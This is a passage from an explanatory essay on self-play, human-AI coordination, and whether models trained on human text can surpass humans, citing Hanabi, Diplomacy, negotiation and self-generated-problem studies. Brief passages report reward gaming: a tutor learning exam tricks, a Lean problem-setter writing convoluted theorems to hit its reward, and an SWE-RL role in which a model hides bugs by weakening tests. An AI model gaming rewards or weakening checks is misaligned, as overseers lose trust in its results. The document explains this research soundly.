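Pluribus did well at six-player poker, so having more than two players isn't always a problem. MacQueen and Wright identify conditions under which self-play still produces a safe strategy, and use a three-player game to show what can go wrong.

In this three-player game, Ann can relax or defend, while Ben and Carl can each attack Ann or each other. Anyone who attacks Ann while she is relaxing takes 1 point from her. If Ben attacks Carl while Carl is attacking Ann, Ben takes 1 point from Carl, and the same applies with their roles reversed. All other attacks have no effect.

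Suppose Ann relaxes while Ben and Carl attack each other, so that everyone scores 0. This is an equilibrium. If Ben alone turned on Ann, he would take 1 point from her, lose 1 to Carl, and still score 0. But if Ben and Carl both turn on her, she loses 2 points and they gain 1 each. Ann's strategy didn't protect her, even though it was part of an equilibrium in a zero-sum game. Defending wouldn't have lowered her score, but she had no reason to learn it while the other two fought each other in training.

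MacQueen and Wright's guarantee requires two things:

- **The game splits into pairs.** Each player's payoff must be close to a sum of payoffs from separate two-player games, each with a fixed total. The number δ measures how far off this approximation is.
- **The equilibrium holds within each pair.** When the players are at or near an equilibrium of the whole game, no one should be able to gain more than a small amount γ in any of the two-player games by changing strategy there.

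A strategy from self-play then does at most (n − 1)γ + 2δ worse against new opponents than it did in training, where n is the number of players. This assumes that the opponents choose their strategies independently. Ann's game splits perfectly into pairs, so δ = 0, but Ben could gain 1 point in his two-player game with her, so γ = 1. With three players, the maximum loss is 2 × 1 + 0 = 2, which is exactly what Ann loses.

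In three-player Leduc poker, δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004 for the strategies that self-play found. The resulting limits on losses were on average about 2.5 times the largest losses MacQueen and Wright measured when they matched separately trained strategies. Both δ and γ were much higher in a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Full-scale multiplayer poker is too large to check directly. MacQueen and Wright didn't analyse Diplomacy, but it seems unlikely to divide neatly into two-player games. For example, if Ben supports Carl's attack on Ann, the result depends on what all three do.

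### Partners who make mistakes

A partner may also fail to play as well as a program expects. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain that this matters more in cooperative games, because assuming perfect play is cautious against an opponent but risky with a partner. In their competitive example, a program chooses a move that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, the program chooses a move that will earn both players 8 points if its partner responds well, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst possible result.

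Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for every onion soup they serve. They recorded people playing together, trained a model to imitate them, and used a separate imitation model as a test partner. Programs trained by self-play did very well with their own copies but much worse with the test partner, struggling even to match a program that only imitated people. A program that had trained with that same partner did far better, so the partner's clumsiness could not fully explain the poor results. The researchers found a similar but weaker pattern with real people.

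*OvercookedV2* (2025) describes these failures in the simplest kitchen. When people did something as ordinary as leaving plates on several counters, the programs sometimes stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, even though they had every skill they needed to make more soup.

### Hanabi and other-play

In Hanabi, two or more players build five coloured stacks of cards, each running from 1 to 5. They can see their partners' cards but not their own. A player can use one of a limited supply of hints to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. A perfect score is 25, and the third wrong play ends the game. Players can save hints by agreeing that a hint also has an extra meaning, such as "play this card now".

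Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 versions of a leading self-play program, varying the network design and the random starting point. The versions averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves but only 2.52 with each other. In one pair, one program hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner treated the hint as "play your second card".

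Hu and colleagues propose a remedy called *other-play*, which makes it harder for a program to rely on arbitrary choices. They illustrate it with a game in which two strangers score only if they independently choose the same one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the other is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, because copies of the same program can coordinate on it and score 1 point. Strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match a ninth of the time, for an average of 0.11 points. They do much better if both choose the 0.9 lever, which is the only one that stands out.

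Ordinary self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), the expected joint score when the players use strategies π¹ and π². Other-play maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable, so training shuffles them separately for each player. A private code that gives red a special meaning then fails, because the partner may see red cards as blue.

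This raised the average score with separately trained partners from 2.52 to 15.32. Also training the programs to predict which cards were playable raised it to 22.07, compared with 17.65 for that extra task alone. Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each kind of program, averaging 15.75 points with an other-play program and 9.15 with a self-play program. The self-play program had averaged 20.99 with separately trained programs of the same design, so working well with other programs did not guarantee working well with people.

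Other-play can't solve the problem of the three lights, though. If the lights are interchangeable, relabelling them at random destroys the information they carried, and the receiver is again right a third of the time. A program trained this way can learn to avoid arbitrary conventions, but it can't discover which ones its partner already uses. English depends on thousands of these conventions, so a program has to get evidence of them from people who speak it.

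Another approach is to train with many different partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, a method that trains a program on deliberately different conventions. In a test with 25 people in one *Overcooked* kitchen, its program was the only one of four to beat the average score people reached with an expert human partner. The result was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.045). *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) found that varying both the partners and the kitchens worked better than earlier methods, in tests that included 73 people. Programs trained in a single kitchen, including CoMeDi's, failed in 100 new ones.

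### How much do people read into a hint?

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (*The Convention Gap*, 2026) used Hanabi to look for communication beyond the literal content of hints. Before each play, they calculated the probability that the card would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards. For example, if these leave eight equally likely possibilities for a card, and three would fit on the stacks, the probability of failure is 5/8. The *convention gap* is the average calculated probability minus the actual failure rate.

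In pairs of human players, the literal information implied that 31.4% of plays would fail, but only 5.3% did, a gap of +26.2 percentage points after rounding. The gap was −0.6 points in pairs of rule-based programs and +16.4 points for people who played with a program, though this last gap depended on the program. People's plays failed 14.4% of the time with a program whose hints took account of what the person was likely to do, and 34.4% of the time with one that gave informative hints without such reasoning, although the literal risk was about the same.

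The most telling cases are plays of cards that no hint had pointed to. Human pairs failed on 22.3% of these plays, far below the 68.5% that the literal information implied. People playing with a program failed on 84.3%, worse than the expected 72.2%. One plausible explanation is that they read a meaning that wasn't there into the program's silence or its hints about other cards.

If the deck is fair and players use only what they see in the game, a gap that persists over many games shows that the partner's choices carried information beyond the literal hints. It doesn't show how much information they carried, or that the players shared a convention, because a partner who tends to hint at playable cards will also produce a positive gap. The programs' overall gap was near zero partly because 81.7% of their plays were certain to succeed, and a certain play always adds zero to the gap. On plays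 that weren't certain, the gap was −3.5 points for programs and +45.2 for people.

Some trained programs also reached +21.7 points when playing with copies of themselves, so the contrast isn't simply between people and AI. The human games came from a website whose community publishes a system of conventions, and casual players would probably show a smaller gap. Fukushima and colleagues caution that a larger gap doesn't mean better play.

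### Staying close to human play

The main repair is to give a program an example of human play and penalise it for moving too far away. Developers first train a model, the *anchor*, to imitate human games. They then have each player i maximise

uᵢ(π) − λ × D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here uᵢ(π) is the player's expected payoff when everyone follows the strategies π, πᵢ is the player's own strategy, and τᵢ is the anchor. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(πᵢ(a)/τᵢ(a)) over the actions a the player chooses. It is zero if the player acts exactly like the anchor, and it grows as the player favours actions that are unlikely under the anchor. λ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. A very large λ gives imitation of the anchor, while λ = 0 gives ordinary self-play.

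Suppose the anchor chooses order A 90% of the time and order B 10% of the time, but B is worth 0.2 more. If everyone else's play stays fixed, the best strategy weights each order by τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ). The player then chooses B 12% of the time with λ = 1, 45% with λ = 0.1, and almost 100% with λ = 0.01.

Bakhtin and colleagues used this objective to train Diplodocus, a successor to DORA. Diplodocus models the other players with a range of λ values, from 0.0001 to 0.1 after the opening turn, so their predicted play resembles human play to varying degrees. It chooses its own move using the lowest value, which leaves it almost free to pick whatever works best against them.

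The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Every game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. The two versions averaged 27% and 26%, while DORA averaged 13%. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the two versions ranked first and third on an Elo scale, and DORA ranked 32nd. Three experts who reviewed the games without knowing which program was which all picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest. They also picked one as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

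The standard error on each Diplodocus score was 4 points, and the second-ranked participant, a person, averaged 25%. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore claim expert-level play but say the results don't prove superiority over the best humans. There is stronger evidence that the anchor helps, and that starting from human play isn't enough without something to keep the program near it. In a separate test against a mix of other programs, the two Diplodocus versions scored 29% and 28%. A program that started from human games but then trained by ordinary self-play scored 15%, and its moves became less human as it trained.

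Meta's Cicero extended this approach to the version of Diplomacy in which players negotiate in writing. Its planning used a human anchor, and a language model trained on messages from human games wrote messages to fit the planned moves. Meta's researchers reported in *Science* in 2022 that Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. This is a strong result for a game that depends on talking, but it doesn't meet the standard for superhuman performance. Cicero also learned its English from people rather than inventing a language in self-play.

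### Does the anchor hold play back?

If λ is above zero, the penalty rules out any action that the anchor never takes. But a neural network usually gives even strange actions some small probability, and the penalty for choosing one is modest. For always choosing an action with anchor probability τ, it is at most λ × log(1/τ). With Diplodocus's usual setting of λ = 0.0001, the penalty for an order that the anchor would choose once in a million times is about 0.0014, or a seventh of a percentage point of the final score. If the order improves the expected result by more than that, the penalty won't prevent it. At λ = 0.1, the penalty for the same order would be 1.4, more than the value of winning the whole game.

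An anchor can therefore leave a lot of room for improvement, especially if it mainly shapes what a program expects of others. Diplodocus was much stronger than earlier programs that only imitated people, and its training kept its predictions of human moves accurate while its score rose. But a program with a human partner may not be able to use the strategy that works best for two programs. In Hanabi, copies of one program average about 24 points using codes that people don't know, and a program can't get those points with a stranger by using the codes alone. People improve their conventions, as the Hanabi community did by publishing its system, but they have to learn the new ones together.

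Much of what makes an explanation good doesn't require new conventions. A teacher can find a better way to explain fractions using words every pupil knows. But the penalty depends only on how unlikely an output is under the anchor, so it applies to original ideas as well as strange uses of words. Diplodocus could use a small λ because its reward depended on the final count of supply centres, so unusual moves raised the reward when they worked and lowered it when they didn't. A program that teaches would need some other way to tell whether an unusual explanation had helped the pupil or merely sounded new.

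## Can a model trained on human text do better than the people who wrote it?

Like Diplodocus, a language model starts from human examples. If it only imitates people, it's hard to see how it could surpass them. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) asks whether human performance is a ceiling for such systems or a level they will quickly pass.

### The imitation ceiling

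Suppose three people write summaries, and readers rate their work 5, 6 and 9 out of 10 on average. A model that imitates all three perfectly will write like each of them a third of the time, so its average rating will be about 6.7, which is better than two of the writers but well short of the best one.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a general version of this. Let f₁, …, fₖ be the writers, let R(f) be the average quality of what f produces, and let f̄ be an even mixture of them all. Then

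R(f̄) = [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)] / k ≤ the highest R(fᵢ)

More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data and a model that fits it perfectly. But it also assumes that all the writers cover the same subjects equally often and that the model produces each continuation exactly as often as they did, and neither has to be true of a real language model.

### Predicting text is harder than writing it

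Language models train on prediction. The usual score is the *log loss*, which for a text of N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × Σₜ log₂ q(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the losses are 1 and 3, so the average loss L is 2. Researchers often report 2 to the power L, called the *perplexity*. In this example the perplexity is 4, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

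Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting human text can require more intelligence than the writers had. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Anyone can write the line "8051, 83, 97" by multiplying, but a model that has seen only "8051" must factor it to predict the rest. Similarly, a journalist reports an election result after the count, but a model predicting the story has to forecast the result. Reaching a low loss can therefore require abilities that the writer didn't need, so improving beyond the human level still lowers the loss.

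This answers the claim that training on human text must stop at human ability, but it doesn't show how far any particular model will get. One reader who defended Yudkowsky's argument conceded that we can infer little from the lowest possible loss about the loss a given system can achieve. A model that predicts text better also won't necessarily write better text. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows you so well that she can predict your mistakes. When she plays you, she makes those mistakes, although she may be much less error-prone herself.

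Language models are already better than people at predicting the next token in a text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess each token in passages of web text before seeing it. They were right 29% of the time on average, while GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, was right 56% of the time. A model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, over about five hours, and still scored 26% to 32%.

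Some of the gap may come from the way models split text into odd fragments, since the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. They also estimated human perplexity by asking 54 people for the relative odds of two candidate tokens. The participants again did worse than small models, perhaps partly because people are bad at stating precise probabilities.

Language models have been better than people at predicting the next token for years, yet Shlegeris and colleagues note that people write more coherent text than GPT-2, one of those models. To predict what follows "My sister collects", a model has to assign accurate probabilities to stamps, coins, vinyl records and debts, whereas a writer needs only one continuation that works and a second sentence that fits it. Predicting well also takes knowledge that hardly affects the quality of writing, such as how often rare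 names occur. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model can be better than people at this task and still plan poorly. Planning matters in a joke, for example, because the opening has to set up a punchline several sentences later.

### Averaging out mistakes

A group can be more accurate than any of its members. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), so it is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such judges, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

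A language model can take a similar vote among the people it learned from. Developers control how it chooses tokens with a setting called *temperature*, written τ. The model usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of weak chess players find the right move in some position, while the rest split evenly among six different blunders. The right move still gets the most votes, because the players who miss it make different mistakes. A model that imitates these players chooses the right move 40% of the time at τ = 1, 73% of the time at τ = 0.5, and almost always when τ is near zero.

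Zhang and colleagues tested this with ChessFormer, a set of models trained to predict the next character in records of games from Lichess, a chess website. The models had no access to a board or the rules. Three models trained only on games between players rated up to 1,000, 1,300, and 1,500, respectively. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two reached a rating of about 1,500, well above anyone in their training data. At higher temperatures they didn't surpass those players, as expected from the ceiling proof. Lowering the temperature helped a lot in a few positions and little elsewhere, which is consistent with weak players mostly playing reasonably until they blunder.

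The third model did not surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data wasn't diverse enough. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied less in the games with higher rating limits. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like a 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but a 1,500 doesn't play like a 2,000 who makes random mistakes. The three sets of games differed in strength as well as diversity, so the experiment doesn't prove that diversity was the cause. The gain disappeared at an amateur level, below the rating of Stockfish's weakest setting in the tests. The researchers add that a model's ability to remove errors isn't evidence that it can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

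A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found the same effect with written facts. The researchers invented a world of people and places, then simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about it. Each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on paragraphs from 100 of these experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the true answer was usually the most common one.

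### When the crowd is wrong, or the best is rare

Majority voting doesn't help when people all make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and always agree, their majority is also right 70% of the time. Voting reduces accuracy when most people are wrong in the same way. Hegeman (2024) reports that people shown AI-generated images of White faces correctly identify them as AI-generated only 31.5% of the time. If three people judged independently at that rate, their majority would be right just 23.5% of the time. Hegeman found that simple averaging failed on such images, but that even a very simple correction for each person's systematic errors worked well, though making that correction requires someone to know which faces are real.

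Rare excellence is a bigger problem for writing. If one writer in a thousand would think of a brilliant opening line and a hundred would use the same cliché, a vote picks the cliché. Good writers also differ for reasons other than error, such as writing for different readers, and averaging away those differences doesn't improve the text. The vote is also over the next token, not finished stories. Zhang and colleagues did find that lower temperatures improved language models' scores on questions about Wikipedia passages, but those questions have correct answers.

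A developer can instead steer a model towards its better sources, for example by asking for the style of an excellent essayist. This is possible if the model has learned to tell writers apart, and ChessFormer's internal representations did carry information about who was playing. But steering only narrows the group that the model imitates. If it then imitates the best essayists perfectly, the ceiling proof applies again, and the model can't do better than the best of them.

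### Knowing more than any one person

A chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky, though no one person is equally good at all three. Abreu and colleagues point out that a model can gain this breadth without averaging, as long as people write mostly about what they know.

Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones correctly, and a doctor does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each is right 60% of the time. If they write equally often about both subjects, a model that imitates them also scores 60%. But if each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the model scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% on both, even at τ = 1. The ceiling proof doesn't apply here because the two experts no longer cover every subject equally. The model also avoids many shared misconceptions, since laypeople may all be wrong about a point of law but write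 about it less than lawyers do. In the simulated world, a model became almost perfect when it learned from enough experts who each knew only 1% of the facts but mostly wrote about those.

A model can also combine what separate people know. If one expert knows where a composer was born and another knows who is mayor of that town, neither can name the mayor of the composer's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues tested a model on questions like this that no single expert could answer. It got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple statistical shortcuts, and rephrasing the training paragraphs in different ways raised its score to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, such as the name of the town, it got more than 60%. Writing out the step makes the task easier because the model only has to recall two facts that somebody already knew.

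Breadth is enough for superhuman performance on tasks that demand it, such as answering questions from every field, but it doesn't make a model better than the best contract lawyer at contract law. Combining fields could lead to original work, but the experiment tested only whether a model could join two known facts, and Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't capture the discovery of new skills.

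### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating humans "in isolation" likely cannot produce superhuman intelligence in many important areas. They think that the human data good enough to improve a strong system is running out, and that it doesn't contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs. Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Silver has since left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, a company based on the idea that AI needs more than imitation, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

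Silver and Sutton also worry that AI systems will inherit human errors. A system that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might explain physical events in terms of spirits, and one that learned from people 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. People got past these ideas by testing them against the world. Silver and Sutton expect an AI system without such tests to become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

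If an expert scores a system's advice before anyone has tried it, the system can't learn a strategy that the expert undervalues. "Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes *grounded rewards*, which measure what happens after the advice is tried. A language tutor could learn from its pupils' exam results, and a health assistant from its user's resting heart rate. The paper's main example of success is AlphaProof, which started with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. It became the first program to achieve a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

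But human text records more than human opinion. Yudkowsky points out that it includes the results sections of scientific papers, and those results depended on the world rather than on what the scientists expected. A model that learns to predict them has to learn something about the world. Old records can also contain the evidence for discoveries that nobody has made yet. Kepler worked out that Mars moves in an ellipse mainly from measurements that Tycho Brahe had already taken. In principle, a model could make such a discovery from text alone, and so know something that none of the writers knew.

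This reply weakens the echo-chamber argument more than it weakens the case for experience. Text contains only the observations people chose to make and write down, so a model that finds a new pattern in them may still need an experiment to check it. Silver and Sutton don't reject human data. They describe experience and human data as "not exact opposites", and AlphaProof started from human data.

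Training on measured outcomes can also go wrong, since an AI tutor that learns from exam results may teach tricks for passing the exam. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* reports that Karpathy considers reward functions unreliable and easy to game. He still prefers reinforcement learning to merely imitating human answers, and he sees promise in environments where models can act and see the consequences.

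It is less clear what learning from the world would add for jokes and stories. Silver and Sutton accept human reactions as grounded rewards when people report an effect on themselves. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. A tutor's explanation can also be judged by its effect, since a pupil can like it and still fail the exam. A joke's effect is that people find it funny, so a model that learned from experience would still be learning from human judgments.

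## Can language models improve by playing language games with themselves?

A game with a fixed scoring rule needs no human judges, so researchers have looked for games that language models can play in words and learn from, as AlphaZero learned from chess. Self-play has its guarantee in two-player zero-sum games, but the players in those games have strictly opposed interests and so have no reason to tell each other anything useful.

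### Why talk is cheap between rivals

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if nobody can check it and sending it has no direct effect on the score. Saying "I have two aces" during a poker hand is an example. Suppose a two-player zero-sum game has value v when the players are silent, and the rules are then changed to let them talk before they move.

1. The second player can ignore every message and play as she would have in silence. This limits the first player to v on average.
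2. The first player can talk nonsense and play as he would have in silence. The nonsense reveals nothing about his cards, so he still gets at least v on average.

The value is therefore still v, and neither player gains from the conversation. Liao and colleagues credit the general point to a 1982 paper by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. A program that only has to reach equilibrium doesn't need to learn to lie well, or even to speak English. A good liar can still win money at a poker table, because people aren't fully rational.

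A designer can get around this by writing rules that make the outcome depend on what the players say, or by adding a judge whose verdict depends on what they say, as in a debate. The designer can also give the players some common interests.

### Deal or No Deal

Liao and colleagues tested how much it matters whether the players' interests align. They compared three versions of Deal or No Deal that differ only in λ, the weight of the other player's share in a player's reward: 1 (fully cooperative), 0 (the original game) and −1 (strictly competitive). They trained GPT-3.5, the most capable model the public could fine-tune at the time, and gave it only the instructions, without sample games.

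In each of up to ten rounds of training, two copies of the model played 500 games. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the dialogues of players who scored above average and used the new model in the next round. They also collected 1,175 games between the models and crowd workers, who earned most of their pay from the points they scored.

| | Original game: before | After | Cooperative game: before | After |
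|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with a copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Average score with a person | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Games with a copy that ended in a deal | 6.8% | 96.4% | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Games with a person that ended in a deal | 13.3% | 76.5% | 32.7% | 64.0% |

The cooperative scores are higher partly because each player receives the combined total. The highest possible average for two copies is 7.5 in the original game and 15 in the cooperative one. The untrained model did much better with people in the cooperative game because they guided it, for example by suggesting what to propose. The trained model's score with people peaked at 11.6 and fell before the tenth round.

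These scores are now out of date. Even at the time, GPT-4 averaged 4.3 and 8.8 with a copy of itself, without any training. The experiment is still useful because it showed that skill from cooperative self-play can carry over to playing with people.

GPT-3.5 mostly learned to complete games. Before training, it invented items, contradicted itself and broke the format, and it abandoned 22% of cooperative games after five errors in a row. After training, it made formatting and rule errors in fewer than 1% of games. The share of messages that GPT-4 labeled false or inconsistent fell from 27% to 6% in the original game and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one.

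There is little sign that training improved bargaining. A deal is *Pareto-optimal* if neither player could do better without the other doing worse. In the original game with people, 8.9% of games ended in such a deal before training and 49.0% afterwards. But among games that ended in any deal, the share was 67% before and 64% after. Liao and colleagues reached the same conclusion from scores against people, which rose with the number of training rounds (a correlation of 0.29), but not when they left out games without a deal (−0.04).

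When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 300 successful games between people, it averaged 4.8 points against people, almost as many as it reached through self-play alone. Two rounds of self-play after this fine-tuning raised the average to 5.7. Self-play could be more valuable for tasks where nobody has collected examples.

### How strict competition failed

With λ = −1, a player who claims every item can't lose. The deal then goes through only if the opponent claims nothing, so the player scores zero or better. Since both players can do this, the value of the game is zero and neither needs to read the other's messages.

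GPT-3.5 learned to submit the items its opponent should receive instead of its own. It picked up this habit from zero-score games that ended in a deal, which the researchers also kept for training because so few games produced a positive score. If two copies both make this swap, their proposals still fit together, so they reached more and more deals with each other. The proposals clash when the other player doesn't make the swap. In preliminary tests, about 95% of games with people ended without a deal, and the model didn't improve against GPT-4 either.

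The minimax theorem guarantees that a safe strategy exists, but unlike regret matching, copying the better half of a few hundred games isn't guaranteed to find it. Liao and colleagues concluded that this kind of self-play needs a starting model that already succeeds reasonably often in the intended way.

### Why the models kept speaking English

Self-play had damaged language in earlier experiments. Liao and colleagues cite two papers from 2017. In one, by Kottur and colleagues, programs that learned to communicate with each other invented codes that people couldn't interpret. The other, by Lewis and colleagues, introduced Deal or No Deal. Its small networks started from human dialogues, but self-play could still make their language drift until people wouldn't understand it. To prevent this, the researchers alternated self-play with more training on human dialogues.

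GPT-3.5 stayed intelligible without any such correction. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may be too few for drift to set in, that better language models may resist it, and that a model trained on text by many people may behave like a varied group of partners rather than a single one. They didn't test these explanations against each other. The training method may also have helped, because it only taught the model to imitate dialogues it had already produced, and a model trained on much of the web starts out producing English.

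The language did change, though. Cooperative players wrote longer messages with more varied words, and often told each other exactly what each item was worth to them. In the original game, the dialogues became shorter and the vocabulary shrank. The swapped proposals are more worrying, because "2 books, 1 hat" is good English but not what the model meant. Readable text therefore doesn't show that a model still uses words as people do.

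### A word game with a winner

In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a zero-sum game whose outcome depends on what the players say. In Adversarial Taboo, an attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it without realizing it. The defender wins by announcing the word, but loses if the guess is wrong. For example, an attacker whose word is "conversation" might ask what two old friends enjoy over coffee. A computer can determine the winner just by searching the defender's messages for the word.

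Every hint that steers the defender towards the word also makes the word easier to guess, so the attacker has to give away some information to have a chance. The defender has less reason to talk, because under the basic rules a player who answers "Hmm" to everything can hold out for a tie. Cheng and colleagues trained their models only on games that somebody won, so the models learned nothing from these ties. Even so, both players came to say less as training went on.

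The models first imitated games that GPT-4 had played against itself, then went through three rounds of self-play. Cheng and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether this improved reasoning on other tasks. For LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from Meta, the average over eight standard tests rose from 49.2 to 50.2 after imitation and 52.6 after self-play. But the self-play stage also included ordinary instruction data, and a model that received such data without self-play reached 51.2, so the gain from the game itself was about 1.4 points. For a second model, Baichuan-2-13B, the same comparison gives a gain of about one point, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly.

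Cheng and colleagues write that language models are getting closer to their "AlphaGo Zero moment", when self-play could rapidly make them better than people. A gain of about a point on standard tests is weak evidence for that. The models won more often at Taboo against GPT-4 after each round, but the researchers didn't report any games against people.

### From poker to mathematics

In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), models played noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, a tiny form of poker played with three cards. The rules of each game determine who wins. Before each move, the model writes out its reasoning, but only the move is sent to the game. Most of the model's text is this reasoning, which avoids the problem of cheap talk because the opponent never sees it.

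Liu and colleagues then tested the models on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model not trained to follow instructions, averaged 34.0% before playing any games. It averaged 43.4% after playing only Kuhn poker and 44.5% after playing all three games, although it had practised no mathematics problems. Training it instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its average to only 39.7%.

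The researchers attribute the higher scores to habits that the games encourage and that are also useful in mathematics. A poker player may go through each case in turn ("if I fold, I lose one chip; if I call, I lose two"), and so may someone solving an equation. Late in training, GPT-4.1 found this kind of analysis in 72% of the games it checked and 71% of the mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These figures are consistent with the researchers' explanation but don't show that the habits caused the improvement.

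Playing against a changing opponent also seems to have helped. A model trained against a fixed Gemini model went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but improved less on the benchmarks than one trained against itself. In self-play, the same network plays both sides, and one side may have an advantage, so Liu and colleagues compared each result with the average for that side. Without this adjustment, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its benchmark scores fell.

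It is harder to tell how much of the reasoning was new. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason from other training, gained only 1.4 points, from 60.4% to 61.8%. Poker may mainly have got the base model to use abilities it had picked up from human text. The model trained on all three games also remained weak at bargaining. It beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in only 33% of negotiations, compared with 54% of Kuhn poker games. Liu and colleagues compared their models only with other models, so we can't tell from the results how they would do against skilled people.

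### Models that set their own problems

A model can use self-play without a contest by making up problems and practising on them. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model writes short Python programs and then answers questions about them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right.

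The model also earns a reward for setting good problems. The reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts in which the model solves the problem, so a problem solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875. Problems it always or never solves earn nothing. As with an evenly matched opponent, the challenge grows as the model improves. Setting and solving aren't strictly opposed, because the model gains nothing by setting impossible problems.

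Two models with 7 billion parameters gained an average of 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points in mathematics, although they had practised only on programming puzzles they wrote themselves. "Zero data" in the paper's title refers only to these puzzles, since both models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out another limit, which is that someone who could interact only with Python might learn every detail of the language but not what programmers have learned from building real software.

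Wei and colleagues therefore gave their model real software projects. In one role, the model breaks a working program and hides the damage by weakening the program's tests. In the other, it sees the missing tests and has to repair the program. The computer runs the tests to check both the bug and the repair. This training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of software problems. The model also did better than a version trained on problems that people had written or selected.

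The benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language. Wei and colleagues left such descriptions out of the training because free text is hard to score automatically. The model still became better at fixing bugs that people describe, even though it never practised describing them.

### How the problems go bad

In chess, a stronger opponent always poses relevant problems, because its moves aim to win the same game. A model that invents its own problems can make them harder without making them more useful. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that this is why earlier systems stopped improving in long runs. They worked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. When they rewarded a model only for setting problems of the right difficulty, it learned to write long, convoluted ones. Eventually, more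 than 80% of its theorems had conclusions that joined several statements with "or".

To fix this, the researchers tied each new problem to a theorem that the model hadn't yet proved, and had a third copy of the model, the *Guide*, rate how relevant and clearly stated the problem was. Lean, not the Guide, still checks whether the proofs are correct. The training set contained 3,323 theorems, from school to undergraduate level. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters had proved more of them than a related model with 671 billion parameters could in four attempts at each. The smaller model had practised on those same theorems, with eight attempts at each in every round, so the result shows the value of persistent practice more than it shows that the smaller model is better in general. The researchers estimate that their method would eventually solve 7% more theorems than ordinary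 reinforcement learning.

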